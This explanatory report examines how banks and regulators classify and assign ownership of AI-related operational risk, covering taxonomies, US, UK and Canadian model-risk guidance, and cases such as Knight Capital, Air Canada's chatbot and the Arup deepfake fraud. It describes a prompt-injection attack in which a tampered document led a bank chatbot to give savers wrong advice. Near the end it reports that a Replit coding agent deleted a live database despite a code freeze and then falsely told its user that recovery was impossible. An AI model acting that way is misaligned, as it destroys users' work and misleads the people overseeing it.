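ORX published an event taxonomy in 2019. *An emergent taxonomy for operational risk*, by Carrivick, Bishop and colleagues, describes how they combined the taxonomies of 58 large financial institutions and used two more to validate the result. The taxonomy has 16 risks at the top level and 61 below them. An early version had separate categories for model, conduct, third-party and information security risk, which match banks' specialist functions much better than the Basel types do. But this also makes overlaps more obvious. The chatbot incident fits fairly well under one Basel type, but it could arguably go under any of these four ORX categories.

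ORX's *Cause and Impact Operational Risk Reference Taxonomy* (2020) used data from 50 firms to add causes and impacts, the two outer parts of the bow tie. Most of the firms' taxonomies still included the four causes in the Basel definition. Their impact categories had changed more. Only a small percentage of firms used financial categories alone, and the others also covered impacts such as damage to reputation or effects on customers.

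The EBA's taxonomy of August 2025 keeps the seven Basel types and adds 26 categories below them. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... supplementing Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026), adopted in May 2026, gives it legal form. According to ORX's *EBA finalises new operational risk event taxonomy* (2025), a bank that has fully adopted the ORX event types can work out most of its EBA codes from them.

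The EBA started from categories that banks already used and merged most of those that accounted for few losses or little money. This method favours old risks over new ones, like the minimum-number rules that Star criticised. To offset this, the EBA kept some small categories whose losses it expected to grow, but it did not create one for AI. In the Commission's text, the only category that mentions AI is "model methodology", which covers errors in the model itself. If an AI system is a component of a model, an error due to it "could fall under the scope of model risk", which leaves the decision to the bank.

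The EBA also states that its taxonomy has no residual category. This is true of the structure but less true of the contents, since two of the 26 categories are ones Star would probably have called residual. One is for breaches of law "other than those specifically assigned to other event types or categories", and the other is "other external events".

### How flags work

A flag marks something that several event types have in common. The Basel Committee suggests one for climate risk, because a flood, a power cut and a lawsuit over misleading green claims belong to different event types. The EBA, which calls flags "attributes", replaced a cyber category in its draft with a flag because cyber losses could arise under many event types. It also turned the old "vendors and suppliers" category into a third-party flag. Each loss has one category but can have any number of flags.

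The Commission's list includes flags for model risk, third-party risk, cyber-attacks and greenwashing (misleading claims about sustainability), but none for AI. The EBA wanted to track greenwashing losses because the number of alleged cases was growing, and the same argument could apply to AI.

ORX has an AI flag. Deloitte's *CTRL + Operational Risk* calls it "AI/ML" (ML stands for machine learning) and says a bank can attach it to an incident whatever its main event type. The flag also applies to ORX's causes and impacts. ORX (2023) confirms that its guidance covers AI and machine learning, but the announcement doesn't define the flag, and non-members have to buy the guidance.

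The flag may also not reach the loss data that banks share with one another. When ORX announced flags for that data, it gave climate, cyber, resilience and third-party risks as examples and did not mention AI. A bank might therefore flag an AI incident in its own records but be unable to include the flag when it sends the loss to ORX.

With an AI flag, whoever records a loss chooses an event type and then marks whether AI was involved. Suppose a bank has three AI-related losses in a year: €45,000 from the chatbot, €30,000 from a system failure and €25,000 from duplicate payments. A report by event type shows three modest losses in three different sections. Filtering by the AI flag gives the full €100,000. The bank can't add the totals for different flags together, because the chatbot's €45,000 also appears in full under the cyber and third-party flags.

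There is some early evidence that flags help. ORX's *The power of a common language*, which describes the first round of loss data shared under the new taxonomy, gives third-party risk as an example of a risk that becomes visible only when banks use the lower-level categories and flags. The data were partial, and ORX has an interest in the success of its own taxonomy.

Carrivick warned the EBA that detailed categories give a false sense of accuracy if firms apply them differently, and that flags often need the most precise definitions because they overlap. Half of the banks in ORX's survey expected trouble identifying "social risk", while none expected trouble with market risk. The survey did not ask about AI, but AI is probably closer to social risk in how hard it is to identify, because a bank would have to decide whether a spelling checker counts as AI and may not know that a supplier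 has added an AI feature to software it bought years ago.

### Coding the chatbot incident

The next table classifies the tampered-document incident under each taxonomy. Each classification is a judgement call, and a careful risk manager could defend the rival category instead.

| Taxonomy | Likely category | Main rival | Likely flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel | Clients, products and business practices | External fraud | None |
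| EBA | Client mistreatment / failure to fulfil duties to customer | Data theft and manipulation | Cyber, third-party, legal, retail |
| ORX | Conduct | Information security | Cyber, third-party, AI/ML |

A reader of the Basel code would learn that the bank failed its customers and how much this cost. The attack, the supplier and the chatbot would appear only if somebody had mentioned them in the description. If the bank classified the loss as external fraud instead, the reader would learn about an attack but not about the savers. Banks must write down their criteria for allocating losses, but the Basel text has no rule for choosing between two types that both fit.

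The EU rule requires a bank to choose the "most relevant" category. The tampered document fits "data theft and manipulation" almost exactly, because that category includes data maliciously manipulated in a bank's systems. The wrong answers fit "client mistreatment" equally well, so two banks could code the same incident differently and both comply. The flags reduce the inconsistency, since the cyber and third-party flags apply in either case. But the record would look the same if an attacker had changed the text of an ordinary web page run by a supplier. It would not show that AI was involved unless the bank decided that the chatbot was a model, and even then the flag would be "model risk".

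ORX classifies a loss by the event that triggered it. The loss falls under information security if the trigger was the tampering, and under conduct if it was the wrong advice. With all its flags, the ORX record is the fullest of the three. It would show that the bank failed its customers through an AI system from an outside supplier, after an attack, but not who has to do anything about it.

Deloitte argues that some AI risks do not fit any of ORX's top-level categories. Its two examples that bear on chatbots are prompt injection, the method used in this attack, and hallucination, in which an AI system produces plausible but false statements. Deloitte seems to confuse causes with events. Prompt injection is a way of attacking a system and hallucination is a way for a system to go wrong, so we shouldn't expect either to be an event type, any more than "typing error" would be. The bad advice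 that savers received does have a category. Deloitte's other point, that AI incidents often fit several ORX categories at once, is much stronger.

The code may also depend on when somebody chooses it. In the first week, the bank has many complaints and no suspicion of an attack, so the contact centre would record client mistreatment without a cyber flag. When the security team finds the document, somebody has to connect it to the complaints and correct the record. Carrivick described a similar difficulty with financial crime, where risk managers often do not know whether a breach was deliberate when they record it. 76% of the EBA-regulated banks that responded did not separate accidental from intentional breaches of sanctions and money-laundering rules.

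### Harm that costs the bank nothing

The most serious limit of all these systems is that they count losses to the bank, so harm to anyone else enters the data only if the bank pays for it.

Suppose that for every €1 of penalties the bank refunded to savers who complained, other savers paid €1 and didn't complain. Those who didn't complain are €12,000 worse off in total, but their losses don't appear in the loss data set. If nobody had complained, the bank would have refunded nothing and recorded a smaller loss. A bank that discourages complaints will therefore record smaller losses than one that looks for the affected customers and repays them.

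Several detailed rules have a similar effect. If a supplier pays for the consequences of an event, the Basel Committee does not count that cost as the bank's loss. Under the European Commission's regulation, banks leave out any loss they fully recover within five working days. These rules make sense for calculating capital, because the bank is no poorer in the end. But a customer whose money was gone for those five days may have missed a rent payment.

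The recruitment assistant that left out applicants' reasons for career breaks would probably leave no record unless one of them sued. Even then, the loss would be awkward to classify, because the Basel category for employment practices includes all types of discrimination, while the Commission's version includes only discrimination towards employees, and a rejected applicant is not an employee.

Banks can record more than the rules require, including near misses and, with ORX's impact categories, effects on customers. But ORX offers its taxonomy as a reference for firms to adapt, so a bank can leave those categories out. Even if a bank includes them, it records customer impact only when someone opens an incident record. If staff do that only when the bank has lost money, the records will still omit the silent savers. To find them, the bank would need a different test for opening a record,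 such as whether an AI system had given wrong information to more than a handful of customers.

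## Whether an AI system counts as a model, software or a service

A bank decides which approval process an AI system must go through, and that choice largely determines who tests the system and who monitors it afterwards. Banks usually have three such processes. Model risk management covers calculations. The software development life cycle, which the technology department runs, covers programs that carry out tasks. Third-party risk management covers services the bank buys.

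In an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre, Michael Hsu asks whether ChatGPT should be treated as a model, software or a service, and concludes that generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or code, has features of all three. ChatGPT calculates an output from an input, as a model does. It also drafts memos, writes code and operates other programs, as software does, and a bank buys it from an outside company, as it would a service.

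Banks have for decades managed products that are a calculation, a program and a service at once, such as credit scores bought from a supplier. Generative AI is harder to manage because the usual tests fit it badly. A model risk team can validate a credit formula by comparing the defaults the formula forecast with the defaults that happened. A chatbot answers thousands of different questions in words, so the team has no similar set of outcomes to check its answers against. Hsu thinks banks need "evals" instead, which are sets of measures of, for example, how often a system states falsehoods. He compares validation and evals to baseball and golf, which both involve hitting a ball with a stick, though skill at one doesn't carry over to the other.

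AI agents are even harder for the three processes to cover. Hsu describes an agent told to earn the highest possible return on a share portfolio by a fixed date. Without human intervention, it researches companies on the web, logs in to a broker's site and trades. Validators could check its forecasts, software testers could check that its orders go through, and vendor managers could read the supplier's contract, but none of those checks would establish whether the agent should have been allowed to trade at all.

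### Two kinds of category error

Hsu calls it a category error to treat AI as "close enough" to something a bank already manages. One form of this error is under-classification, or putting things that differ in important ways into the same category. His example is the AAA credit rating before 2008. Treating very different debts alike was convenient for the dealers who sold them, the investors who bought them and the regulators, but it also hid the risk and made it grow faster.

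The other form is a weak or outdated taxonomy, such as the deposit categories that banks and supervisors relied on before the run on Silicon Valley Bank. Hsu argues that these categories no longer fit the depositors, who had changed.

A bank could make either error with AI. It under-classifies if it sends a spelling checker and a trading agent through the same approval because both are programs. Its taxonomy goes out of date if it approves a chatbot that only answers questions and the supplier later lets it issue refunds. Hsu adds that category errors can reinforce themselves, because people respond to the categories. If software approval takes two weeks and model validation takes six months, staff who want a new tool have reason to call it software.

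### Three responses

Hsu expects banks to respond in one of three ways:

- **Shoehorn.** The bank fits AI into one or more of its existing processes, perhaps with a committee to coordinate them.
- **Integrate.** The bank starts from each use of AI, works out which processes it touches, and modifies and joins them. An assistant that the bank builds itself to search its own documents may need model and software checks but no vendor checks.
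- **Separate.** The bank writes a new framework for AI alone, which borrows from all three processes.

Hsu thinks banks differ too much in how they use AI, and the technology is changing too fast, to settle on one approach. He thinks banks and regulators should judge each approach by its results and revisit the choice often. He doesn't recommend waiting, because he believes that banks lost more by adopting digital technology too slowly than too quickly, and that the same may soon be true of AI.

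Each response can leave an incident without an owner, but in a different way. Shoehorning AI into an existing process misses any risk that the process does not test for. Integration creates overlaps, so the bank needs a rule for who leads. A separate framework has one obvious owner, but the bank must then decide what counts as AI, and "AI" is an even broader label than "AAA".

Hsu says it would be a category error to put AI through model risk management alone, and that putting it through all three processes could also be one if they miss what is distinctive about AI. Almost any arrangement could then be a category error, so the idea works better as a warning than as a test a bank could apply to its own policy.

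### How American regulators redefined "model"

From 2011 until April 2026, American bank supervisors relied on guidance known as SR 11-7. It consisted of a letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), and a longer attachment, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. On 17 April 2026, these two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 26-2.

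| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What a model is | A quantitative method, system or approach | A complex quantitative method, system or approach |
| What it applies | Statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories, techniques and assumptions | Statistical, economic or financial theories |
| What it produces | Quantitative estimates | Quantitative estimates |
| What is outside | More qualitative approaches | Simple arithmetic, rule-based software with no such theory behind it, and generative and agentic AI |
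| The harm in "model risk" | Adverse consequences, including damage to reputation | Adverse financial consequences |
| How often to review a model | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Which banks | All, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |

The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reads the new definition as an attempt to reduce the number of systems that count as models (*Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). The narrower definition of harm could also matter, because a formula that wrongly turns away customers at no cost to the bank fits the 2011 wording more easily than the 2026 wording.

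The effect of the change on generative AI depends on how the AI is used. Suppose a language model reads loan applications and gives each applicant a percentage chance of default. That is a quantitative estimate, so the system could count as a model under the 2011 definition. The new guidance excludes the system because it is generative, but still covers a conventional formula that produces the same percentage.

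The loss is less clear for a customer-service chatbot, because it may never have counted as a model. The 2011 definition required a quantitative output, and the customer sees only sentences. But a language model produces those sentences by calculating a probability for each possible next word. The Federal Reserve and OCC described a model as having an input component, a processing component that makes estimates, and a reporting component that turns the estimates into useful business information. Whether a chatbot fit that description could have depended on how determined or busy the validator was.

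The guidance now covers only part of some systems. If a language model extracts incomes from payslips and passes them to a credit formula, only the formula counts as a model under the guidance. Validators should still examine the formula's inputs, so they may discover that the incomes are wrong, but fixing the language model that misread them would be somebody else's job.

### What the footnote leaves to the bank

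The agencies put the exclusion in a four-sentence footnote. They call generative and agentic AI models "novel and rapidly evolving" and exclude them from the guidance for that reason. Defenders of the change rely on the third sentence, which says that a bank should use its own risk management practices to decide which controls are "appropriate" for anything the guidance does not cover. In the last sentence, the agencies confirm that the guidance still applies to traditional models and to AI that is neither generative nor agentic.

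The footnote's stated reason is novelty, not low risk, so it gives a bank no grounds for treating an AI agent as safe. But the third sentence contains few specific requirements. It applies to "any tools, processes, or systems" outside the guidance, so it covers both an agent that moves customers' money and a spreadsheet that adds up a column. The bank decides what is appropriate, and the agencies do not say which function within the bank should do the work. They also do not define "generative" or "agentic", so a bank must decide for itself how to treat an ordinary fraud model to which the supplier has added a text generator.

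In the 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve wrote that more qualitative approaches, which fell outside its definition of a model, "should also be subject to a rigorous control process". For a chatbot that never met that definition, the April change replaced the call for a rigorous process with a call for an appropriate one, and neither text named an owner for the process.

The OCC bulletin announcing the guidance to national banks, *Model Risk Management* (2026), repeats that generative and agentic AI are outside the guidance's scope but leaves out the third sentence, about the bank's own practices. A banker could easily miss it.

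Another footnote preserves the agencies' power to act against "unsafe or unsound practices stemming from insufficient management of model risk". A bank probably could not avoid such action by arguing that the guidance excludes chatbots and that a chatbot's failures are therefore not model risk, because the agencies' power over unsafe practices comes from statute, not the guidance.

### Whether the carve-out opened a gap

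The case that it did appears in an opinion article, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. The article accepts that the old guidance fitted large language models badly and was slowing careful banks down. Its complaint is that the agencies removed a framework without replacing it. The argument has five premises:

1. Before April 2026, banks put generative AI through model risk management.
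2. That process gave each system a named owner, an independent validator, performance thresholds and monitoring.
3. The new guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI.
4. No other rule or guidance supplies those things for it.
5. Banks tend to neglect work that supervisors have not asked for.

If all five are true, some AI systems have lost the people whose job was to test and watch them.

The first premise has some support. The ABA Banking Journal (2026) quotes Rob Nichols, head of the American Bankers Association, as saying that banks evaluate their use of AI under the model risk framework "in many cases". But Nichols did not separate generative AI from older kinds, and a bank that had always treated chatbots as software lost nothing in April. The second premise describes the old process as written. It is less convincing for agents that work in a chain, where one agent's output becomes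 the next one's input. The article notes that a mistake can then spread through the chain, and an owner for each model would not necessarily own the result.

Nobody disputes the third premise. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026) responds mainly to the fourth and fifth. It argues that existing expectations for risk management still apply, that the laws on what banks do with AI's output have not changed, and that auditors will follow the data wherever it goes, for example from a generative AI tool through a credit model into the bank's reserves for bad loans. Sullivan & Cromwell agree on the law, concluding that the excluded tools are subject to the expectations that apply to banks in general.

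The reply also weakens the second premise by arguing that validation before use is nearly impossible for a system that its supplier keeps updating and staff keep putting to new uses. If so, the carve-out removed a safeguard that did not work very well. Keeping the safeguard might even have been harmful, because a bank that cannot get a defensive AI tool through validation remains exposed to attackers who use similar tools without validating them.

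The article and the reply disagree partly because they quote different documents. The article, which finds a gap, quotes the OCC's bulletin, which omits the sentence about general duties, while the reply quotes the whole footnote. The agencies did say something brief about what replaces the old expectation, so the claim that they were silent is too strong.

The reply shows that a bank still has a duty to manage its AI, but not that any particular function inside the bank has that duty, which is what closing an ownership gap would require. It advises banks to "know who is accountable", which leaves each bank to decide who that is. The opposing article says that every existing area of governance must adapt, including procurement, legal, compliance and internal audit. Without a rule for who leads, the responsibilities of these areas would overlap.

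The carve-out probably did the most damage at banks that had copied the regulators' definition of a model into their own policies. If such a bank only updates the definition, its model risk team can decline every generative system from then on, even though nobody has assigned them to another team. A bank that wrote its own, wider definition can carry on as before. Sullivan & Cromwell suggest that the new guidance may even support banks that keep their existing tailored frameworks. The carve-out removed a default owner, but whether a gap followed depends on what each bank did next. Neither article has figures on how many banks reassigned the work.

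Supervisors can make general duties effective by asking about them, and they have begun to do so. In June 2026, *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that regulators were raising AI in routine bank examinations. By October, regulators were stepping up these efforts, according to six people cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners have some of the tools they need.

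Asking questions only works if a bad answer has consequences. Federal regulators have recently made it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism of a bank. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants the regulators to scrap those policies because they could obstruct oversight of risks that AI makes worse. State attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the agencies on agentic AI, as Pape (2026) reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*.

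### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners published on 4 November, covers the AI that banks already use for lending, payments, fraud detection and customer service. The OCC took the term "super intelligence" from an executive order and applies it to everything previously called artificial intelligence, along with the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities".

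The OCC states that model risk principles apply to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, and that the framework is "more applicable" to generative and agentic AI, which the April guidance left out. The framework has sixteen components in six "pillars". Two components, human controls and cybersecurity, each appear under two pillars.

| Pillar | What it concerns | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
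| Risk | What happens if its output or action is not fit for purpose | Risk classification and criticality assessment |
| Control | How to prevent unauthorised or unsafe actions | Human controls; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable for it | Governance and accountability; human controls; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency |
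| Resilience | How the bank detects, contains and recovers from failures | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls work | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge |

Model risk management is on the list, so some of what the agencies removed in April has come back in a weaker form. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), says that certain model risk principles "may be instructive" for generative AI. Banks may adapt how often and how widely they test a system, and how independent the testers are, because the system may change often or give different answers to the same question.

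The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk category, and does not require banks to set a separate limit on how much AI risk they will accept. It reasons that AI introduces or increases risks that banks already classify as operational, compliance or credit risk. This approach is closest to what Hsu calls integration. It avoids putting every AI system under one heading, but it keeps any gaps between the existing categories.

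The OCC's method for sorting AI uses into risk tiers is more of a departure. A bank may base the tier on how bad a failure could be, how much decision-making it has handed over to the system, and how closely people oversee it, with less weight on technical sophistication. For example, the OCC says a simple rule-based agent that can start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. The April guidance would exclude that agent both because it follows fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them and because it is agentic. Morrison Foerster lists further factors, including whether the bank can reverse a decision, how it affects customers, and what data and systems the AI can reach.

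These tiers let a bank decide how much attention a system needs without first settling whether it is a model, software or a service. The recruitment assistant that left out career breaks fell outside every function's definition, but anyone who considered what it could do to applicants would give it a fairly high tier. The agent that steered late payers towards expensive repayment plans might still be missed, because the OCC's "risk" pillar covers output that is not fit for purpose, and the agent did exactly what the bank wanted. To catch it, a reviewer would have to give more weight to the effect on customers than to the bank's target.

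A tier does not identify an owner, however. The framework comes closest to doing so under governance and accountability, where, in Morrison Foerster's summary, the board and senior management "may" identify accountable executives and an owner for each use of AI. A bank's inventory of AI systems may record who owns each one, and its internal reports may cover incidents and compensation to customers. Together with the parts on containment and recovery, these suggestions cover preventing a harm, handling it and learning from it. If the invented bank had followed them, its inventory would have named the chatbot's owner, who would have been the obvious person to deal with the refunds, the security bill and the supplier's invoices.

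The framework's questions are only suggestions. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC says the framework sets no expectations for banks and that they need not use it to assess themselves. An examiner can ask who owns a chatbot, but a bank with no answer has not breached the framework. Most bankers will probably read it anyway to see the questions in advance.

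The framework is also for one agency's examiners. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that state agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, and that their umbrella group published its own set of AI questions, documents and risk tiers in September 2026. Two banks with the same chatbot may therefore face different questions about it.

In April the OCC wrote that the agencies planned to issue a request for information on model risk "in the near future", asking banks and the public for evidence before deciding on new guidance. The request would pay particular attention to generative and agentic AI. In May the law firm Goodwin, in *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), took the OCC's half-yearly risk report as another sign that guidance was coming. The agencies do not appear to have published the request by early December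 2026, more than seven months after the OCC announced it.

### Keeping AI within model risk

British and Canadian regulators chose to leave AI inside the definition of a model. The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement on the subject, SS1/23, took effect in May 2024. Its definition of a model closely follows the American wording of 2011, but allows the output to be qualitative as well as quantitative. The model risk team at the bank with the £20 fee turned a chatbot away because it produced sentences instead of estimates, which would be hard to do under the British definition. The regulator also expects each bank to make a named senior manager responsible for its model risk framework. The statement applies only to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital, which excludes many smaller banks.

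Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions lists AI and machine-learning methods among the techniques in its definition of a model. The definition appears in Guideline E-23, which the office published in September 2025 and which takes effect in May 2027. The guideline refers to "results" where the American texts refer to "quantitative estimates", and it applies to insurers as well as banks.

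Both regimes give generative AI a default owner for oversight, while American banks now have to choose one themselves. A default owner brings the risk of shoehorning that Hsu describes. A model risk team that must accept a chatbot may test the accuracy of its answers thoroughly but never check who can add documents to the folder the chatbot reads. The tampered-document attack would then succeed against a validated chatbot, unless information security also had a duty to check that access.

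An international bank has to reconcile these definitions. It could use the widest one everywhere, but its American model risk team would then examine systems that it isn't expected to examine under any American guidance. If the bank instead followed each country's definition, its model risk team might be responsible for a chatbot in London while nobody was responsible for the same chatbot in New York.

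## Real incidents tested against the categories

The five incidents below happened to a stockbroker, an airline, an engineering firm, a software entrepreneur and an AI developer. None of them is a bank, but little is public about how they sort their own risks, so the incidents are tested against the categories that banks use.

Incident records often show that nobody acted, but seldom that nobody was responsible for acting. The task may have had no owner, or its owner may have failed to do it. A missing owner is documented only if someone examined the firm's procedures and found that they assigned the task to no one. Otherwise, it is inferred from the outcome.

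The five cases also cannot show how common gaps are. They became public because a regulator, a tribunal, the police, an angry customer or the developer described them, and a harm that nobody inside a firm takes responsibility for is less likely to become public.

### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital Americas was a stockbroking firm that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its automated order router, SMARS, malfunctioned for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The router predates modern AI, but the incident is a useful precedent because the software acted on its own and faster than staff could understand what it was doing. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight agreed to the order without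 admitting or denying the findings.

SMARS split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to stock exchanges and other venues. In late July, Knight installed new code on its SMARS servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still held an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a switch that had once turned Power Peg on. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, and had not tested the function again. So when customers' orders reached the eighth server, the switch turned Power Peg on, and it kept buying and selling long after the orders were filled. From 212 customer orders, Knight traded more than 397 million shares. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short another $3.15 billion.

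Knight had a warning before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails that named SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them. This differs from the shirking Sagan described, in which people relax because they expect a colleague to act. As far as the SEC found, no Knight procedure required anyone to read the emails, so employees had no such duty to leave to a colleague.

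Knight also handled the incident badly. It had no procedures to guide staff in a serious incident and relied mainly on its technology team, which looked for the fault while the router was still trading. The team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. Senior staff could see a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen did not display the limit, raise an alarm or stop the orders. According to the SEC, the technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

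At least two tasks therefore had no owner, reading the warnings and deciding when to disconnect, and a regulator documented both gaps. But Knight did have people responsible for reviewing its market controls, and they did it badly. Its compliance department led the assessment of those controls, a supervisory group carried out regular reviews, and senior managers in the business approved that work. The reviewers never considered what would happen if SMARS itself failed, and staff disagreed about whether some of the review procedures required them to evaluate the controls or only to confirm that they existed.

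By the banks' definitions, the incident was an operational risk event. On a broad definition it was also a conduct matter, since Knight disrupted the market for everyone else. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Knight also failed to mark many of its short sales as short. A security team could argue about whether an accidental software failure was a cyber incident. The router was not a model, because it produced no estimates, and Knight's own staff had installed the code that failed.

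A better list of categories would hardly have helped Knight on the day. Its staff did not spend the 45 minutes arguing about what kind of risk it was, and a federal rule already required brokers to have controls against erroneous orders. The SEC thought that a written procedure for a second person to check the installation could have prevented the event. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under that rule.

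Categories might have made more difference nine months earlier. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks kept using test data after a weekend disaster exercise, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight limited that system's hours, changed one of its controls and added an item to a checklist. In effect, it classified the loss by its cause, leftover test data. If it had classified the loss by the event, wrong prices and orders reaching the market, someone would have had a reason to ask which other systems could do the same. The SEC similarly criticized Knight for reacting "narrowly" to prevent only the exact problem from recurring. It is hard to know whether asking about other systems would have led anyone to a disused function on SMARS.

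### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. Moffatt used Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver, and read in an answer from the site's chatbot that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page on the same website that gave the opposite policy. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two one-way flights, applied for the reduced fare within the 90 days and did not get it.

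The dispute went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided on 14 February, is best known for the airline's argument that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Air Canada did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took the argument to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called this a remarkable submission and rejected it, because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. The lawyer Barry Sookman (2024) sees the decision as an incremental step from earlier law, which dealt with pre-programmed tools.

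Air Canada disowned its chatbot in a legal defence, made months after the event to avoid a small payment. The argument sounds like a clear example of an ownership gap, but it is very little evidence of who inside the company was responsible for the chatbot.

The emails in the case are better evidence, and they support the opposite conclusion. On 5 February 2023 Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Three days later an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. So somebody had accepted the complaint, identified the error and reported it for correction. Air Canada still did not pay. It offered a C$200 coupon and then fought the claim until it lost, a year after the admission.

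The gap explanation fails here because an owner existed, knew the facts and made a poor decision. The representative may have had no power to approve a refund, which would mean that the airline had separated the job of identifying the error from the power to pay for it. But Air Canada as an organisation later responded to the claim and chose not to pay.

There may have been a gap in prevention. Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, but the decision doesn't establish whether nobody had the job of comparing its answers with the fare rules or somebody had the job and missed the contradiction. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of the chatbot, so it is also unclear whether the chatbot used a language model or whether an outside supplier built it. The incident may therefore have involved model risk, third-party risk,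 both or neither. It was certainly a conduct matter, because the airline misled a customer, and it was an operational loss.

A different taxonomy would probably not have helped Moffatt, because the type of problem was never in doubt. It would have been most useful for finding other customers the chatbot had misled. A grieving passenger who believed the airline's first refusal would have left no case on record, but a count of wrong chatbot answers would have given somebody a reason to look for such people. The sum in Moffatt's case was also far too small for a bank's loss data set, which starts at €20,000.

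### The fake video call at Arup

In early 2024, criminals used AI to steal HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) from Arup, a London-based engineering and design firm. An employee in the finance department of its Hong Kong office received a message, apparently from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain, about a confidential transaction. Fortune (2024) reports that the employee was suspicious at first. He then joined a video call in which the chief financial officer and other colleagues were all deepfakes. According to Dezeen, he made 15 transfers to five Hong Kong bank accounts and discovered the fraud when he raised the matter with headquarters.

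Arup told the police in January. The police described the case in February without naming the company, and Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim. The South China Morning Post reported that the city's police had never seen a fake video conference used in such a scheme.

The Arup incident was external fraud, one of the seven Basel event types, and so an operational risk. It may also have been a cyber incident, depending on the definition. An Arup spokesperson told CNN, in a story carried by KTVZ, that "none of our internal systems were compromised". If so, the fraud probably falls outside the Financial Stability Board's definition. Yet it began with a phishing message, which security teams in many firms train staff to recognise. Model risk does not apply, because the only AI system involved belonged to the criminals.

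That last fact matters for any plan to assign AI incidents to whoever owns the AI system involved. Even a complete inventory of Arup's AI systems, with a named owner for each, would not have listed the one used in this incident.

Security staff could have prevented the loss by blocking the message, a fraud team by warning about fake calls, and the finance department by requiring more checks before such large payments, which averaged more than HK$13 million each. The press accounts do not explain which of them was responsible for confirming a senior manager's identity on a call, or whether a second person approved the transfers, so a gap in prevention is only an inference. A good alternative explanation is that Arup had owners for all the relevant controls but did not foresee that criminals could fake a whole meeting, in which case it failed to identify the risk rather than to assign it. The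 employee doubted the message, but he was persuaded by seeing and hearing what seemed to be people he knew, which until recently was strong evidence of who they were.

Reclassifying the fraud would probably not have saved the money. A call or message to headquarters finally exposed it, and the same check would work against a forged letter. A payments team that insists on this check doesn't need to know whether AI is involved. The AI label would be more useful afterwards, for counting frauds of this kind across a firm or an industry.

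### Replit's coding agent

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor and founder of SaaStr, was building an app with an AI coding agent from Replit, a platform for writing and running software. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing without permission, but it deleted his live database. According to the newsletter Leo's Lightbulbs, the database held records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.

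The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data with a rollback. This was wrong, and Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually. A press interview quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit with the recovery instead. The OECD incident monitor's entry, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), describes the data loss as permanent, which conflicts with both accounts. If the data was recovered, the lasting harm was mostly Lemkin's lost time and trust, and the incident was close to a near miss.

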